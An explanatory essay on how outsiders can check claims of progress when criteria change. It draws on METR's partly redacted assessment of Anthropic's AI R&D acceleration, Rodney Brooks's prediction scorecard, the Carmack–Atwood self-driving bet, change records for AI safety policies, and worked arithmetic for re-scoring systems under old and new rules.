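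Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions, including that the public report had understated the acceleration. However, METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

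That is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere is part of the risk METR was assessing. But it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. A judge that depends on a company for access has some reason to stay on good terms with it, but in this case METR published an unwelcome finding.

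### Brooks's scorecard

People can also make public commitments, so that strangers can check the result. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050.

Most of Brooks's entries take one of three forms. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means by 2031, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. When a date arrives, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He has never edited the original predictions or dates and adds his comments in a separate column, so anyone else can mark the predictions too.

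In 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for outcomes that look like what he predicted but, in his view, aren't what companies had promised. Waymo's taxis, with their remote staff, are the main example. The label is useful because forcing such cases into "right" or "wrong" would hide the disagreement. But Brooks decides what goes in the category, and it can keep a prediction from being scored as wrong when many readers would score it that way.

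In mid-2026 Brooks also changed a rule against his own interest. He had predicted that driverless taxis, by which he meant "really driverless" ones, would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he now counts Waymo-style services with remote staff towards the 50, which makes the prediction easier to disprove. He announced the change and explained that the world had "changed out from under" him.

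He seems not to have applied the relaxed rule to his other taxi prediction, about arbitrary pick-up points in a single city before 2032. If remote help is acceptable there too, Waymo has already proved that prediction wrong. He still expects to be right about the 50 cities under the relaxed rule, because he is confident that Waymo can't grow that fast. Readers can notice the inconsistency only because he left both predictions in place.

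In the same post, Brooks judged seven predictions before their dates had passed and marked them with asterisks. Most of these early judgments seem unlikely to change, but he had little to gain by making them early.

### The wager between Carmack and Atwood

A bet adds an opponent, who has a reason to object if the other side reinterprets the terms. In March 2022 John Carmack, who co-created the game Doom, and Jeff Atwood, who co-founded the website Stack Overflow, bet $10,000 for charity. Carmack wins if fully autonomous cars that meet SAE Level 5 are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030.

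Their choice of Level 5 settles whether Waymo's taxis count. Those taxis are Level 4, so Carmack can't win because of them, however many cities they serve. The terms also describe a trip in which someone gets in, picks a destination and doesn't need to pay attention to the driving.

But manufacturers assign SAE levels themselves. If a carmaker labels its car Level 5 in 2029 and the car won't drive in a blizzard, the two men will have to decide whether the label is enough to settle the bet. They might also disagree about whether the car may get remote help. And SAE International has revised the standard since they made the bet, so they may need to agree on which edition applies.

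### When the wording fails

In 2025, the prediction market Polymarket had a dispute of this kind over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. People had bet more than $200 million on whether he would wear one before July. At a NATO summit in June, he wore a matching black jacket and trousers without a tie. Many news outlets called this a suit, but the market resolved to "No" after a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token.

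Critics suspected that some voters had money on the outcome. Even a neutral judge would have struggled to decide, because the question relied on credible reporting and didn't define "suit". Some reporters used the word loosely and others avoided it.

The terms "unattended" and "fully autonomous" can fail in the same way. Before a test begins, the people who wrote the criterion could describe ten borderline cases to the judge and ask for a ruling on each. For a delivery robot, one case might be a student who holds a door open without being asked. If the judge can't decide, or two judges disagree, the writers can still fix the wording.

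### What different change records reveal

Even a clear criterion may need to change, and people can judge the change only if they can find it. Zhu, whose study of AI safety policies measured how much companies leave out of their own accounts, distinguishes three kinds of record: a marked-up text, an itemised list and a narrative announcement.

Suppose the campus robot's delivery limit goes from 30 minutes to 40 in a document with dozens of other edits.

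| Record | How the change might appear | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Marked-up text | "30" crossed out and "40" inserted, among 60 corrections of spelling and layout | Every edit, but not which ones matter or why the company made them |
| Itemised list | "Delivery limit extended from 30 to 40 minutes" | The change and its direction, if the company put it on the list |
| Narrative announcement | "We have updated our delivery standards to reflect campus conditions" | The company's reasons, and perhaps that something about delivery changed |

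Zhu tested the value of marked-up text on one revision of Anthropic's policy, from version 3.0 to 3.1. It contained 61 commitments and five material changes. The marked-up copy showed all five changes, while Anthropic's other accounts of the revision fully described only three.

Itemised lists of changes vary a lot in how specific they are. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a blog post with a bulleted summary of changes. One bullet describes a specific change, which is that OpenAI would now handle risks from AI persuasion outside the framework. Others have headings such as "Sharper capability categories" and "Clarified capability levels", which present the changes as improvements. A reader would need the old text to find out what had become looser.

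Companies don't always keep old versions available. Anthropic's separate compliance document has an itemised list of changes covering four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site hosting the document, so readers can't check the list against them. Zhu also found nine cases in which companies had replaced a file with a differently worded one but kept the same address or version label.

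The best record would combine a marked-up copy with a list of the important changes, with the old wording, new wording and reason for each. The company should also keep every earlier version online and publish its hash, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly differ if anyone edits even one character. This takes very little effort. Critics will probably seize on every loosened phrase, which may worry the company, but they already do that with changes they discover themselves.

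### Re-scoring

A change record shows that the rule moved. To find out how much of a reported gain came from the move, somebody has to score the new system under the old rule. Write S(system, rule) for the score. The reported gain then splits into two parts:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(new, old)]

The first bracket is the improvement under the old rule, and the second is the effect of the new rule on the new system.

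Suppose last year's robot scored 60% under the 30-minute rule. This year's robot scores 66% under that rule and 85% under a 40-minute rule. The company announces a rise from 60% to 85%, or 25 points. Six of those points (66 − 60) come from improvement in the robot, and the other 19 (85 − 66) come from the extra ten minutes.

The split can look different if the new rule is the base, because the old robot benefits from the extra ten minutes too. Here is what might have happened to 100 deliveries by each robot:

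| | Within 30 minutes | 30 to 40 minutes | Later or never | Score, old rule | Score, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old robot | 60 | 15 | 25 | 60% | 75% |
| New robot | 66 | 19 | 15 | 66% | 85% |

Under the new rule, the improvement is 85 − 75 = 10 points, and the rule change accounts for the other 15. Both splits are correct. The new robot kept ten more parcels than the old one from being very late or lost, but it delivered only six more within half an hour.

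Whether the robot improved can depend on which rule is used. If 28 of the old robot's parcels had arrived between 30 and 40 minutes, it would have scored 88% under the new rule. The new robot would then be 6 points better under the old rule and 3 points worse under the new one. The company could still announce a gain of 25 points by comparing the old robot's score under the old rule with the new robot's score under the new rule.

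A university that signed up for 30-minute deliveries should use the old rule, while one that never minded a short wait will learn more from the new one. The company can serve both by publishing all four scores. Some analysts average the two splits, which here attributes 8 points to improvement and 17 to the rule change, but the average doesn't measure improvement under either rule.

With 100 deliveries for each robot, the 95% margin of error on the 6-point improvement is about 13 points, so there may have been no improvement. The margin on the 19-point rule effect is smaller, about 8 points, because that effect is measured by scoring the same deliveries twice. With 2,000 deliveries for each robot, the margin on the improvement falls to 3 points.

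### When the old system no longer runs

A company can calculate the split under the old rule from the old published score and a test of the new system under that rule, even if it has retired the old model or scrapped the old robot. To do this, it has to keep the old test and its instructions.

Scoring the old system under the new rule is harder, but the company can often do it if it kept detailed records. With a log of arrival times, it can apply a 40-minute limit to last year's deliveries, and with a weather log, it can leave out rainy days. Records don't help if the new rule covers situations the old system never encountered, such as deliveries in snow.

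Without detailed records, the company can still work out limits on the old robot's score under the new rule. A longer time allowance can't turn a success into a failure, so the old robot would have scored at least 60%. If its owners know that at least ten of the 100 parcels never arrived, it would have scored at most 90%. The improvement under the new rule is therefore between −5 and 25 points.

Sometimes the old test is unusable too, for instance because its answers have leaked. The company can then use other systems with scores on both tests to estimate how scores convert. One such system is rarely enough. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33% on the revised version, so the revision either added 17 points or roughly doubled the score. An old model that got 40% on the original would get 57% on the new version in the first case and more than 80% in the second. Several systems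 with a range of scores would show which pattern fits better.

If no bridge exists, the company should start a new series of results and leave a visible gap in the chart where the old series ends.
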